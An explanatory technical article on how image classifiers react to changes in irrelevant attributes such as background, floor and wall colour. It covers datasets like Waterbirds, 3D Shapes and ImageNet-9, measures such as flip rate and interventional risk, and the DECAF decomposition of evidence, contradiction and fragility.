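# Robustness of image classifiers to background and floor-colour changes, and training for invariance to irrelevant attributes

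## Irrelevant attributes, interventions and invariance

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures instead of following hand-written rules. Such a network can do very well on an ordinary test and still return a different label when someone repaints the floor under an object, or cuts a gull out of a seascape and pastes it in front of a forest. Robustness research measures how often labels change in this way. Invariance training aims to prevent these changes, ideally without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

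### From pixels to a label

For each class on its list the network computes a score, a number that can take any value. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here s(k) is the score of class k, and K is the number of classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a gull a score of 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", which makes the probability of "waterbird" 0.88. If a new background lowers the waterbird score to 0.5, the probability drops to 0.62, but the predicted class stays the same, so someone who recorded only predicted classes would miss the change. For this reason, Lei You (2026) treats bare class labels as usable but probabilities and scores as more informative in *DECAF*, a method for analysing how classifiers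 respond to changed images.

The network's scores depend on its internal weights, which training adjusts. The network starts with some set of weights and computes class probabilities for labelled images. The loss on each image is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the gull example, the loss is 0.13 on the first background and 0.47 on the second. An optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the common name for the standard version, empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the weights that minimise the average loss over the training images. That average does not distinguish the pixels of the bird from the pixels of the lake, so the network can learn to use any regularity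 in either that lowers the loss.

### Changing one thing at a time

An attribute is a property of the scene that can vary by itself, such as floor colour, wall colour or object shape. An irrelevant attribute is one that does not determine the correct label for the task (much of the literature calls this a "spurious attribute"). An intervention sets one attribute to a new value while everything else in the scene stays fixed. The images before and after the intervention differ only in that attribute and are called a matched pair. A classifier is invariant to an attribute if no intervention on it changes the output, which can mean the predicted class alone or, more strictly, the probabilities. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that labels every image "landbird" is invariant to every attribute.

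Comparing error rates on test images sorted by floor colour can be misleading, because floor colour may be correlated with other attributes that affect the errors. Intervening avoids this problem by changing only the floor colour. For example, suppose a classifier misjudges 20% of small objects and 2% of large ones, whatever the floor colour. If 90% of red-floor images show small objects, but only 10% of the others do, the error rate is 18.2% on red floors and 3.8% elsewhere, even though repainting the floor in any of these images would not change the classifier's output.

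The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose red floors raise the error rate from 20% to 30% for small objects and from 2% to 5% for large ones, but nine in ten red-floor images show large objects and nine in ten other images show small ones. The overall error rate is then 7.5% on red floors and 18.2% elsewhere, so red floors look safer even though they increase errors for both sizes of object.

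Face analysis provides a real example. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, started from an earlier study in which three commercial systems misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women more often than that of other groups. The test photographs showed members of six national parliaments. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so hair length and skin colour varied together, and either could have caused the errors. The team used an image generator to make grids of synthetic faces designed to differ only in chosen attributes, and human annotators checked what had actually changed. They tested two gender classifiers and found that errors were linked to gender and skin colour under the observational method, but to gender, hair length, age and facial hair under the experimental one.

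That result needs caution because all four authors list Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, the faces are synthetic, and the generator cannot perfectly isolate one attribute, which is why annotators were used. The commercial systems did fail dark-skinned women more often on the original photographs, but the experiment casts doubt on the cause. The cause matters for fixing the problem, since an engineer who blames skin colour will collect different training pictures from one who blames hair length.

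More generally, ordinary test results cannot establish whether a classifier is robust to interventions, because statistical guarantees for a trained model assume that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. An intervention changes that distribution, so the guarantees no longer hold, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out. An unintended mismatch between carefully controlled training data and the images a deployed model receives has the same effect.

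### 3D Shapes

Exact interventions are easiest when a computer renders the scene. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) provides 64 × 64 pixel colour images of a single object in a plain room. Six attributes determine each image: floor colour (10 values), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4) and orientation (15). Every combination occurs exactly once, giving 480,000 images.

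Because the collection is complete, changing an image's floor colour only requires looking up the image with a different floor-colour index and the same other five indices. Each image has nine such partners. The name "orientation" is slightly misleading, because *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) lists the same 15 values as camera angles, so an intervention on it shifts the view of the whole room.

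In the full grid, floor colour is also uncorrelated with the other attributes. Each floor colour appears with the same 48,000 combinations of those attributes, so the difference in error rate between red and blue floors is exactly the average effect of changing the floor colour. Matched pairs also show how many individual predictions change. A classifier might get 90 of 100 scenes right with blue floors and 90 right with red ones, but make its ten errors on entirely different scenes. Changing the floor colour would then change 20 predictions while leaving the error rate the same.

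Which of the six attributes are irrelevant depends on the task and cannot be determined from the images alone. Wall colour, for example, is irrelevant when the task is to name the object's shape, but not when the task is to name the wall colour. *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) defines 64 classes by object colour, size and shape, such as "tiny red cube". Floor colour, wall colour and orientation are therefore irrelevant, so changing the wall from yellow to green does not change the class. Object colour is relevant here, although a shape classifier should ignore it.

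An attribute can also matter only because it changes how another attribute relates to the label. In one of the tasks that You built, the label follows the object's colour in one wall context, and this relationship is reversed in the other. Wall colour is not the label, but a classifier invariant to it could not do the task. Whether invariance is desirable therefore depends on what the classifier is for.

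### Waterbirds

Photograph collections do not contain every combination of attributes, and the most common compromise is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues assembled from two existing collections. They cut birds out of photographs that came with pixel-level outlines and pasted each one onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a "waterbird" (seabirds and waterfowl) or a "landbird" (every other species), so the background is the irrelevant attribute.

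The training set is deliberately lopsided. In it, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Each combination of label and background forms a group, with the counts that *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
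| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) counts a landbird in 98.4% of the training images with a land background and a waterbird in 85.2% of those with a water background. A rule that uses only the background is therefore right on 95% of the training set. The same rule is right on half of the test set, which splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

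Clean accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged test images with the same mix of groups as the training data. The Waterbirds test set has a different mix, so Sagawa and colleagues average the accuracies of the groups, weighting each by the group's share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would have a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

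The measured gap is less extreme but still large. The team fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by ordinary average-loss training until it fitted every training image. It reached 97.3% clean accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, clean accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy 21.3%. After a single pass through the data, they were 93.8% and 6.7%. Across these runs, clean accuracy fell by less than four points while worst-group accuracy fell by more than fifty, so clean accuracy gave almost no indication of how badly the last network did on its worst group.

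Papers differ in how they compute average accuracy on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports plain accuracy over the whole test set, without weighting groups by their share of the training set. The imaginary classifier above, which fails on every waterbird on land, would score about 89% on this measure instead of 98.8%. The paper's ordinarily trained ResNet-50 reached 93.6% plain accuracy and 74.9% worst-group accuracy, and only the worst-group figure can be compared directly with the earlier work.

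The dataset has other limits. Each bird appears on only one background, so comparing groups means comparing different birds rather than matched pairs. Collections such as ImageNet-9, which puts the same foreground on several backgrounds, come closer to matched pairs. Some of the original labels were also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes both the original dataset and a corrected version, *Corrected Waterbirds*, and also tests what happens when the mix of species inside a minority group shifts. Most of the methods it compares lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy under this shift, so accuracy on a group such as "waterbirds on land" depends on which species the group contains.

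### Shortcuts and leftover sensitivity

A classifier can respond to an irrelevant attribute for two different reasons, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

In the first case, the attribute agreed with the label in the training data, so the model learned to use it because doing so lowered the loss. This is called a shortcut, and the Waterbirds background is the standard example. Models are particularly prone to using backgrounds because, as Roder and Schweighofer note, backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image. A model relies less on a shortcut when it trains on more correlation-breaking examples, which are images where the attribute disagrees with the label it usually accompanies. Waterbirds has 240 of these, the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, which make up 5% of the training set. When Roder and Schweighofer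 removed them and trained in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

One can set up the same situation in 3D Shapes, as You did by training shape classifiers on images where wall colour agreed with the shape label 95% or 99% of the time. A network that had learned only the wall colour would score 95% on test images with 95% agreement and 5% on test images with 5% agreement. A network that used only the shape would score the same on both. Reversing the correlation at test time therefore reveals a shortcut that clean accuracy does not show.

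In the second case, the attribute never carried any information about the label, but the output still changes with it. This is leftover sensitivity. The floor's pixels enter the network whether or not they matter, and training suppresses their influence only as far as that influence raises the loss. If a change of floor lowers the probability of the correct shape from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss rises by about 0.02 and the predicted class does not change, so training does little to remove the sensitivity. Such a network may appear sound on clear, complete images. The sensitivity can become visible when the image is blurred, noisy or only partly shown, because the evidence for the shape is then weaker and a small effect from the floor can determine the predicted class.

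Floor colour is the irrelevant attribute in another of You's experiments, in which classifiers name the shape in an image. It has almost no effect on their output for the complete image, but some of them react to it strongly while the image is still partly degraded. One network can therefore show both behaviours, though the experiment does not show how common this is, because training deliberately encouraged the reaction in the most sensitive models. A shape classifier from the same work is perhaps more telling. Its total responses to floor colour and to the true shape were nearly equal over a series of partly degraded images, although only the shape had a real effect on its output for the complete image.

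The training data determine whether a classifier's dependence on an attribute is a shortcut or leftover sensitivity. Dependence on floor colour is a shortcut if red floors mostly appeared with cubes, and leftover sensitivity if every floor colour appeared equally often with every shape. A matched pair on which the predicted class changes is consistent with either, so telling them apart requires knowing how the attribute and the label were correlated in training. Adding examples that break the correlation can remove the advantage of a shortcut, but a classifier with leftover sensitivity may have been trained on data with no correlation to break.

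## Building matched image pairs and measuring the response

Shortcuts and leftover sensitivity both appear as a change in the classifier's output between two matched images, so measuring either one starts with making pairs. Researchers find the second image in a rendered dataset that contains every combination of attributes, render a scene again with one setting changed, paste a cut-out object onto a different background, or have a generative model produce the changed image. The first method guarantees that only one attribute changes, but it works only for toy scenes. The other methods handle more realistic images, but each gives up part of that guarantee.

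### Looking up a partner in 3D Shapes

Each 3D Shapes image has nine exact partners that differ only in floor colour, and the experimenter has to choose which to use. Burgess and Kim spaced the ten hues evenly, so neighbouring floors look more alike than floors several steps apart, and a classifier may react to a large change of hue but not a small one. You's method pairs the colours by a fixed rule, so that applying the rule twice restores the original image, and averages the results of two such rules. Testing all nine partners would be more thorough, but it would take ten classifier runs per scene instead of three.

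The weakness is that the scenes are small and very simple. The object is never partly hidden, and the floor has no pattern. A classifier that passes every floor-colour test on these scenes could still fail on a photograph of a mug on a patterned carpet.

### Rendering a scene again

A 3D renderer can make pairs from more lifelike scenes. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) presents software for this. The user supplies a 3D model of an object and a set of surroundings, then chooses which settings to vary, such as pose, zoom, surface texture or background. The software renders the combinations, runs the classifier on each picture and records the predictions.

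The team tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. Since mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, the team suspected that the network relied on the contents. They filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The predicted class stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. One different prediction among the many mixtures was enough to exclude a viewpoint, so the other 79.3% is not the rate at which a typical change of liquid changes the prediction.

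The team used 408 panoramic environments as backgrounds. Each panorama also lights the object. This is physically correct, but it means that moving the mug from a field to a room changes its shading as well as the background. The classifier was most accurate when the mug appeared against skies, fields and mountains, where mugs are rare, and least accurate indoors and in cities. This complicates the idea that a classifier simply expects objects in their usual places. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, which suggests that clutter was at least part of the problem.

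Rendered objects can also differ from photographed ones in ways that affect recognition. In easy poses on a plain white background, the network recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time and the rendered mug 13.4% of the time, compared with 84% and 42% for ImageNet photographs of those classes. The rendered baseball scored 100%, against 66% for photographs. The liquid test therefore used a mug that the network rarely recognised even in easy poses. Uncertain predictions change easily, so some of the instability may come from that particular 3D model.

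Leclerc and colleagues tested whether their findings carried over to real objects. For each physical object, they chose five rendered scenes that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated each scene in a studio and photographed it. The network got the same result, right or wrong, on the photograph as on the rendering in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, possibly because their surfaces are hard to model. The method also needs a good 3D model of every object, which requires an artist or careful scanning.

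### Cutting out and pasting: ImageNet-9

Pasting doesn't need 3D models because it starts from photographs. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) groups ImageNet classes into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class, or 4,050 in all.

The team kept only photographs in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object. They then used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the object's outline. To obtain a background without its object, they found the largest rectangular strip outside the box and filled the hole with repeated copies of it. They then pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, and removed test images by hand when the cut-out was very poor or still contained much of the old scene.

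Xiao and colleagues filled holes in the images by tiling. They avoided neural networks trained to fill holes, which would give smoother pictures, because such networks can add information. For example, a network trained on many pictures of insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

Four of the resulting test sets keep the original object:

| Test set | What surrounds the object |
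|---|---|
| Only-FG | Black |
| Mixed-Same | A background from the object's own class |
| Mixed-Rand | A background from a class drawn at random |
| Mixed-Next | A background from the next class in a fixed list |

In Mixed-Rand, the background carries no information about the label, though it sometimes comes from the right class by chance. In Mixed-Next, the background for a given class of object always comes from the same wrong class, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds will tend to make one predictable mistake on each class. Only-FG replaces the background with black, which is itself unusual, so a lower score there could reflect either the missing scene or the black surround.

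Mixed-Same is needed because pasting damages images even when the background has the right class. Cut-outs have rough edges and may carry traces of the original scene. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Comparing the originals directly with Mixed-Rand gives a drop of 19.9 points, which looks like heavy reliance on the background. But 13.9 of those points disappear as soon as one pastes the object onto a background of its own class. Only the remaining 6.0 points come from changing the background's class, and this is the background gap:

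background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

This control works if pasting does equal damage in both sets, which is plausible but not certain. A green fringe left around an insect might matter more against a grey street than against leaves. The pasted object also keeps its original lighting, whereas an object in a rendered scene takes on the light of its surroundings.

The Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of a picture share the object, but their backgrounds differ in brightness, colour and clutter as well as in class. If the prediction changes between them, the classifier responded to the background, but a single pair doesn't show which of these properties caused the change. Averaging over thousands of objects largely removes the effects of brightness, colour and clutter from the background gap, since both sets contain randomly chosen backgrounds. To remove them from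 a flip rate, one would also have to count how often the prediction changes between two backgrounds of the same class.

### Generating the changed image

Generative models can produce changes that are hard to render or paste. *ImageNet-E* (2023) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, to edit an object's background, size, position and direction. The method still needs an outline of the object, and it is limited by the generator's weaknesses. The test set is small, partly because this generator did not draw people well.

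Some attributes can't be cut out of an image because they can affect all of it, as a patient's age can in a chest X-ray. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) generate images showing how an X-ray might have looked if the patient had been a different age or sex. Their model first infers from the image the patient's individual characteristics beyond the recorded attributes. It then changes the age or sex and regenerates the image, keeping the patient's other characteristics.

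As with the synthetic faces that Balakrishnan and colleagues used, it is hard to know whether the generator changed only the intended attribute. In medical images, an unintended change can alter the correct label. For example, if older patients in the generator's training data had fluid around the lungs more often, a poor generator might add fluid when asked only to make a patient look older. A classifier that then changed its answer from "healthy" to "diseased" would be correct about the edited image.

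### What to compute from a pair

In a hypothetical two-class task with four matched pairs, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.95 to the true class on the unchanged images. After the intervention, these become 0.85, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95.

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the unchanged images minus accuracy on the changed ones. With two classes, the prediction is right whenever the true class gets more than 0.5, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, a drop of 50 points. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the predicted class changes. The second and third predictions change, so the flip rate is also 50%.

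The accuracy drop and the flip rate agree here only because both flips go from right to wrong. A flip from wrong to right would cancel one of those flips in the accuracy drop but still count towards the flip rate. A background gap can hide flips in the same way because it is also a difference between two accuracies.

Neither measure registers a change in probability that leaves the predicted class alone. The mean absolute change does:

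mean absolute change = (1/N) × Σ |p′(i) − p(i)|

N is the number of pairs, and p(i) and p′(i) are the true-class probabilities before and after the intervention. The four changes are 0.05, 0.40, 0.15 and 0, so the mean is 0.15. Without the absolute value, a rise on one image would cancel a fall on another.

Many attributes can take more than two values, so an image can have more than two versions. The variance over interventions is the variance of the classifier's probability across the versions of one image, averaged over images. It is 0.012 in the example, where each image has two versions, including the unchanged one. The second image accounts for 86% of that figure but only 67% of the total absolute change, because variance squares the deviations and so gives large changes more weight.

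The interventional expected risk, defined by Ibrahim and colleagues, averages the loss instead of the probability, first over all versions of each image and then over images. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, the unchanged images in the example have an average loss of 0.22 and the changed ones 0.48, so the interventional expected risk is 0.35.

The same team also computes a measure that first averages the probabilities over the versions and then takes the loss of that average. This order partly hides the instability one is looking for. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in one version and 0.01 in the other has an average probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Averaging the losses instead gives 2.31, because the confident mistake has a very high loss.

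Worst-case loss takes the highest loss among each image's versions and averages these over all images. In the example it is 0.48, because no image has a lower loss after the change. A less extreme variant averages over the worst fraction of versions, such as the worst four out of 16.

Any worst-case figure depends on how many versions someone tried, since adding versions can raise it but never lower it. Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of objects. Their background gap, which measures the average accuracy lost with an arbitrary background rather than the worst one found, was at most 22 points for every network in their main comparison.

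### A test of the measures on chest X-rays

A useful measure of robustness should get worse when someone deliberately makes a classifier more biased. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90.

They then added bias in three ways. In one series, they raised the disease score of every female patient by 0.5, then 1, then 2. In the second, they removed most diseased men and healthy women from the training data, so that sex became a shortcut. In the third, they removed training images in a similar way to link disease with old age. Each series starts from the unbiased classifier and increases the bias in three steps, for nine steps in total. The table gives the number of steps at which each measure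 rose, averaged over three runs, for two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| Measure | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Trained on CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test loss | 6.33 | 7.00 | 6.66 |
| Loss of the averaged probability | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| Interventional expected risk | 8.66 | 8.00 | 8.33 |
| Worst-case loss | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

The interventional expected risk tracked the added bias better than ordinary test loss in every setting, though on MIMIC-CXR the advantage was only one step in nine. Worst-case loss was less reliable, perhaps because a single badly drawn version can determine it.

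The first series on CheXpert shows that ordinary test loss can fail to reveal a bias. As the extra score for women rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, test loss barely changed (0.444, 0.445, 0.443), while the interventional expected risk rose from 0.594 to 0.724 to 0.771. The added score may have partly cancelled an existing error in the classifier. On the original images, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of disease fell from 0.030 to 0.019 when the extra score rose from 0 to 0.5.

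These measures track changes in bias better than they establish its absolute level. Even the unbiased classifier had an interventional expected risk of 0.594, well above its ordinary loss of 0.444. The classifier may already have been sensitive to age and sex, or the generated X-rays may have been harder to classify. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend using them alongside conventional tests on outside data.

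Unlike the loss measures, flip rate and variance don't require a diagnosis, so a hospital could compute them on new patients before anyone knows who has the disease. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the flip rate was 14.3% for the unbiased classifier, 18.8% with an extra score of 1 for women, and 24.3% with an extra score of 2.

### Pairs that agree only when the image is complete

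All these measures compare finished images, so they can miss leftover sensitivity that appears only when an image is degraded. Part of the reason is that in a two-class task, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it barely changes once that difference is large. If a clearly visible cube puts the score for "cube" 5.5 ahead on a red floor and 6 ahead on a blue one, the probabilities are 0.996 and 0.998.

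If we blur the picture until the shape contributes almost nothing, the floor's half-point effect might leave "cube" 0.25 behind on red and 0.25 ahead on blue. The probability of "cube" is then 0.44 on red and 0.56 on blue, so the predicted class changes. The floor has the same effect on the scores with or without the blur, but it hardly changes the probability when the classifier is nearly certain.

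A network may also really react more to the floor in a blurred image, since it may never have trained on blurred images, leaving its behaviour on them unconstrained. Comparing scores instead of probabilities would help distinguish the two explanations. In the cube example, the difference in scores stays at 0.5 throughout.

To observe such reactions one needs a reveal path, a series of partly degraded versions of an image that ends at the full image. For a matched pair, both paths start from the same uninformative picture and degrade the two images equally at every stage. You's method for 3D Shapes mixes the image with random noise:

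x(t) = μ + √t × (x − μ) + √(1 − t) × η

Here x is the full image, μ is the average image of the collection, and η is noise with the same overall pattern of variation as the images. At t = 0 only the average image and noise remain, and at t = 1 the image is complete. Both images in a pair get the same noise, because different noise could change the output by itself.

For ImageNet-9, the main path starts from a blurred average of the two images and fades into each image over nine stages. An alternative path divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and reveals the patches in order, starting with those where the two images differ most.

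### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

A reveal path gives a difference in output at every stage, and the sizes of these differences add up to a total response. A large total can come from a classifier that depends on the attribute in its final answer, or from one that reacts only while the image is degraded. DECAF (Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, And Fragility), which You published as a preprint in August 2026, splits the total into parts to distinguish these cases.

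Let q be the output under study, such as the probability of the true class, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the two images of a pair. The response at stage t is

r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t))

The final difference, d = r(1), is the response on the complete images. A threshold ε decides whether that difference is large enough to count. If |d| ≥ ε, the pair is active and a = 1. Otherwise the pair is null and a = 0. The sign of d, written s, is +1 or −1. The three parts at each stage are then

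evidence: e(t) = a × max(s × r(t), 0)

contradiction: c(t) = a × max(−s × r(t), 0)

fragility: f(t) = (1 − a) × |r(t)|

In an active pair, responses in the same direction as the final difference count as evidence, and responses in the opposite direction count as contradiction. In a null pair, every response counts as fragility. Averaging each of these over stages and pairs gives E, C and F, which add up exactly to the average total response.

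"Evidence" is a confusing name when the attribute is irrelevant. It means that the response agrees with the final effect, not that the attribute is good evidence for the label. In a shape task, high evidence for floor colour is a fault because the answer on the complete image depends on the floor.

Here is an example with three stages, a threshold of 0.02 and the true-class probability as the output. The weights follow the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last stages half the weight of the middle one.

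| Stage | Weight | Active pair: x⁺, x⁻ | Response | Null pair: x⁺, x⁻ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45, 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.700, 0.305 | 0.395 |
| t = 1 | 0.25 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.01 |

The final difference in the active pair is +0.40, so the last stage contributes 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 to evidence. The response had the opposite sign at the halfway stage, which contributes 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 to contradiction. The final difference in the null pair is only 0.01, so all its contributions count toward fragility, for a total of 0.50 × 0.395 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.20.

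Both pairs have a total response of 0.20, but the attribute strongly affects the complete image in the active pair and barely affects it in the null pair. Averaged over the two pairs, E is 0.05, C is 0.05 and F is 0.10.

You proves that this is the only possible split under three rules: the parts must add up to the size of the response; null pairs must contribute only to fragility, and active pairs must never contribute to it; and the direction of the response must determine whether it counts as evidence or contradiction. The proof takes the threshold as given, so it does not establish that a sharp cut-off is the right way to separate null pairs from active ones.

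The threshold can make a large difference. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 makes the null pair active, since its final difference is exactly 0.01. Its entire response of 0.20 then counts as evidence instead of fragility, although the classifier's behaviour has not changed. Over a large test set, the number of pairs near the threshold limits the effect. If the output is a probability and 3% of pairs have final differences between 0.01 and 0.02, moving the threshold from one value to the other can change E, C or F by at most 0.03. You used 0.02 for ImageNet-9 and repeated the calculation with 0.01 and 0.05. The amounts shifted between the parts, but the main conclusion about reveal paths held.

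The choice of path matters a great deal. With the same classifiers and complete images, replacing the gradual fade with patches multiplied the total response by about 1.8 and more than quadrupled fragility, but changed the evidence little. The weights matter too. With equal weights on the three stages of the example, the null pair's fragility would be 0.135 instead of 0.20.

Fragility does not identify a cause either. The classifier may be close to a decision boundary, its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, or the degraded pictures may be unlike anything it trained on. The result matters more in practice if the degradation resembles conditions the classifier will meet. Blurring is a reasonable test for a camera that may be out of focus, while missing patches are closer to what happens when other things partly hide the object.

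## How classifiers respond to changes of floor, wall and object colour

You's experiment tested wall colour as a shortcut, with the colour matching the shape label 95% or 99% of the time. It used two networks, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Each combination of network and agreement rate was trained from two random starting points, for a total of eight training runs. The analysis used 52 checkpoints, copies of the networks saved partway through training.

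Reversal vulnerability measures how much a network depends on the shortcut:

reversal vulnerability = accuracy at 95% agreement − accuracy at 5% agreement

Vulnerability is 0 for a network that uses only shape and 0.90 for one that uses only wall colour. Another network might always be right when wall colour and shape agree, but follow wall colour half the time when they disagree. Its accuracy would be 0.975 in the first test and 0.525 in the second, so its vulnerability, the difference between the two, would be 0.45.

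The evidence margin is a test of whether DECAF's evidence score reveals the same dependence. It is the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape, so it is high when the wall has the larger effect on the answer. Across the 52 checkpoints, the margin had a correlation of 0.936 with reversal vulnerability (90% interval 0.885 to 0.961). The interval comes from resampling whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, but there were only eight runs. The result also doesn't show that finding a shortcut requires a reveal path, since reversal vulnerability uses only complete images.

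Vulnerability changed during training in six of the runs, and in each the margin tended to move with it. In the other two runs, both of small vision transformers trained at 99% agreement, the model relied on the shortcut throughout training.

The loss may help explain why it is so much harder for a network to stop relying on wall colour at 99% agreement. In a task with two equally common shapes, a network that uses only wall colour minimises its loss by giving the matching shape a probability equal to the agreement rate. Its average loss is then 0.199 at 95% agreement and 0.056 at 99%. Learning the shape can reduce the loss by at most that amount, so the possible improvement is about 3.5 times smaller at 99%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-18 runs at 99% did change during training.

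### Attributes with almost no effect on the complete image

A second experiment covered all six attributes of 3D Shapes and used 30 networks trained on five two-class tasks. In three tasks, the label depended on one attribute: object colour, wall colour or object shape. In the fourth, it depended on a combination of object colour and shape. In the fifth, wall colour determined which attribute the label depended on. Floor colour was irrelevant in all five.

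Testing each network on each attribute gave 180 combinations. In 125 of them, the attribute had almost no effect on the output for the complete image. In these cases, an average of 96.8% of the response along the reveal path was fragility. In the 48 cases where the attribute clearly mattered, the response averaged 64.1% evidence, 12.5% contradiction and 23.4% fragility.

The 96.8% follows largely from the definition of fragility, because an attribute with almost no final effect produces mostly null pairs. The other 3.2% must come from individual pairs whose final difference reached the threshold. The percentage is also only a share of the response, so it doesn't show how large the response was.

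Ranking attributes by total response alone can put them in the wrong order. In 7.32% of comparisons between an attribute with almost no final effect and one that mattered, the attribute with almost no effect had the larger total.

### When wall colour changes the effect of object colour

You's task in which the wall reverses the relationship between object colour and label is one of three. They are identical on one kind of wall, where the label is the object's colour (one of two groups of colours), and differ on the other kind:

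| Task | Label on the second kind of wall | Effect of object colour there |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Object colour | Preserved |
| Gate | Object shape | Removed |
| Invert | The opposite colour group | Reversed |

Wall colour is irrelevant only in Direct. If both kinds of wall and all combinations of colour and shape are equally common, a classifier that ignores the wall can score 100% on Direct, at most 75% on Gate and at most 50% on Invert. It can reach 75% on Gate by always following object colour, which gives the right answer for every image with the first kind of wall and for half of those with the second.

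The 30 networks trained on these tasks all reached at least 99.87% accuracy, so they had learned the intended rules. The next test measured the effect of changing the object's colour while switching the wall to the other kind in up to half of the cases. It used these wall changes instead of blur or noise, so the images stayed complete.

As an example, suppose that changing the object's colour changes the probability by 0.90 on the first kind of wall, and that the wall switches in 30% of cases. The three tasks then give:

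| Task | Evidence | Contradiction | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gate | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Invert | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

Total response is the same for Direct and Invert, although the effect of object colour reverses in one of them. Evidence is the same for Gate and Invert. Only contradiction shows that an effect has reversed. In the trained networks, contradiction correlated at 0.961 with the rate at which predicted labels swapped, while total response correlated at −0.036.

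### Why networks rely on colour

The two vision transformers that never stopped using the shortcut relied on wall colour even though shape predicted the label better. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied what networks do when neither attribute predicts the label better. They call an attribute that predicts the label a cue, and their training data contained several cues that each predicted it perfectly.

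The team added colours to dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. They used three categories each of colour, shape, scale and orientation, and trained on images in which each class had its own colour, shape, scale and orientation. One class might contain only small red squares at one angle, for example, and another only larger green ellipses at a different angle. Any one of these cues was enough to classify every training image.

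The test images also contained all the other combinations, such as a small green ellipse. A network that uses only colour gives the answer for "green" for every green object. Its answers agree with each of the other cues a third of the time by chance.

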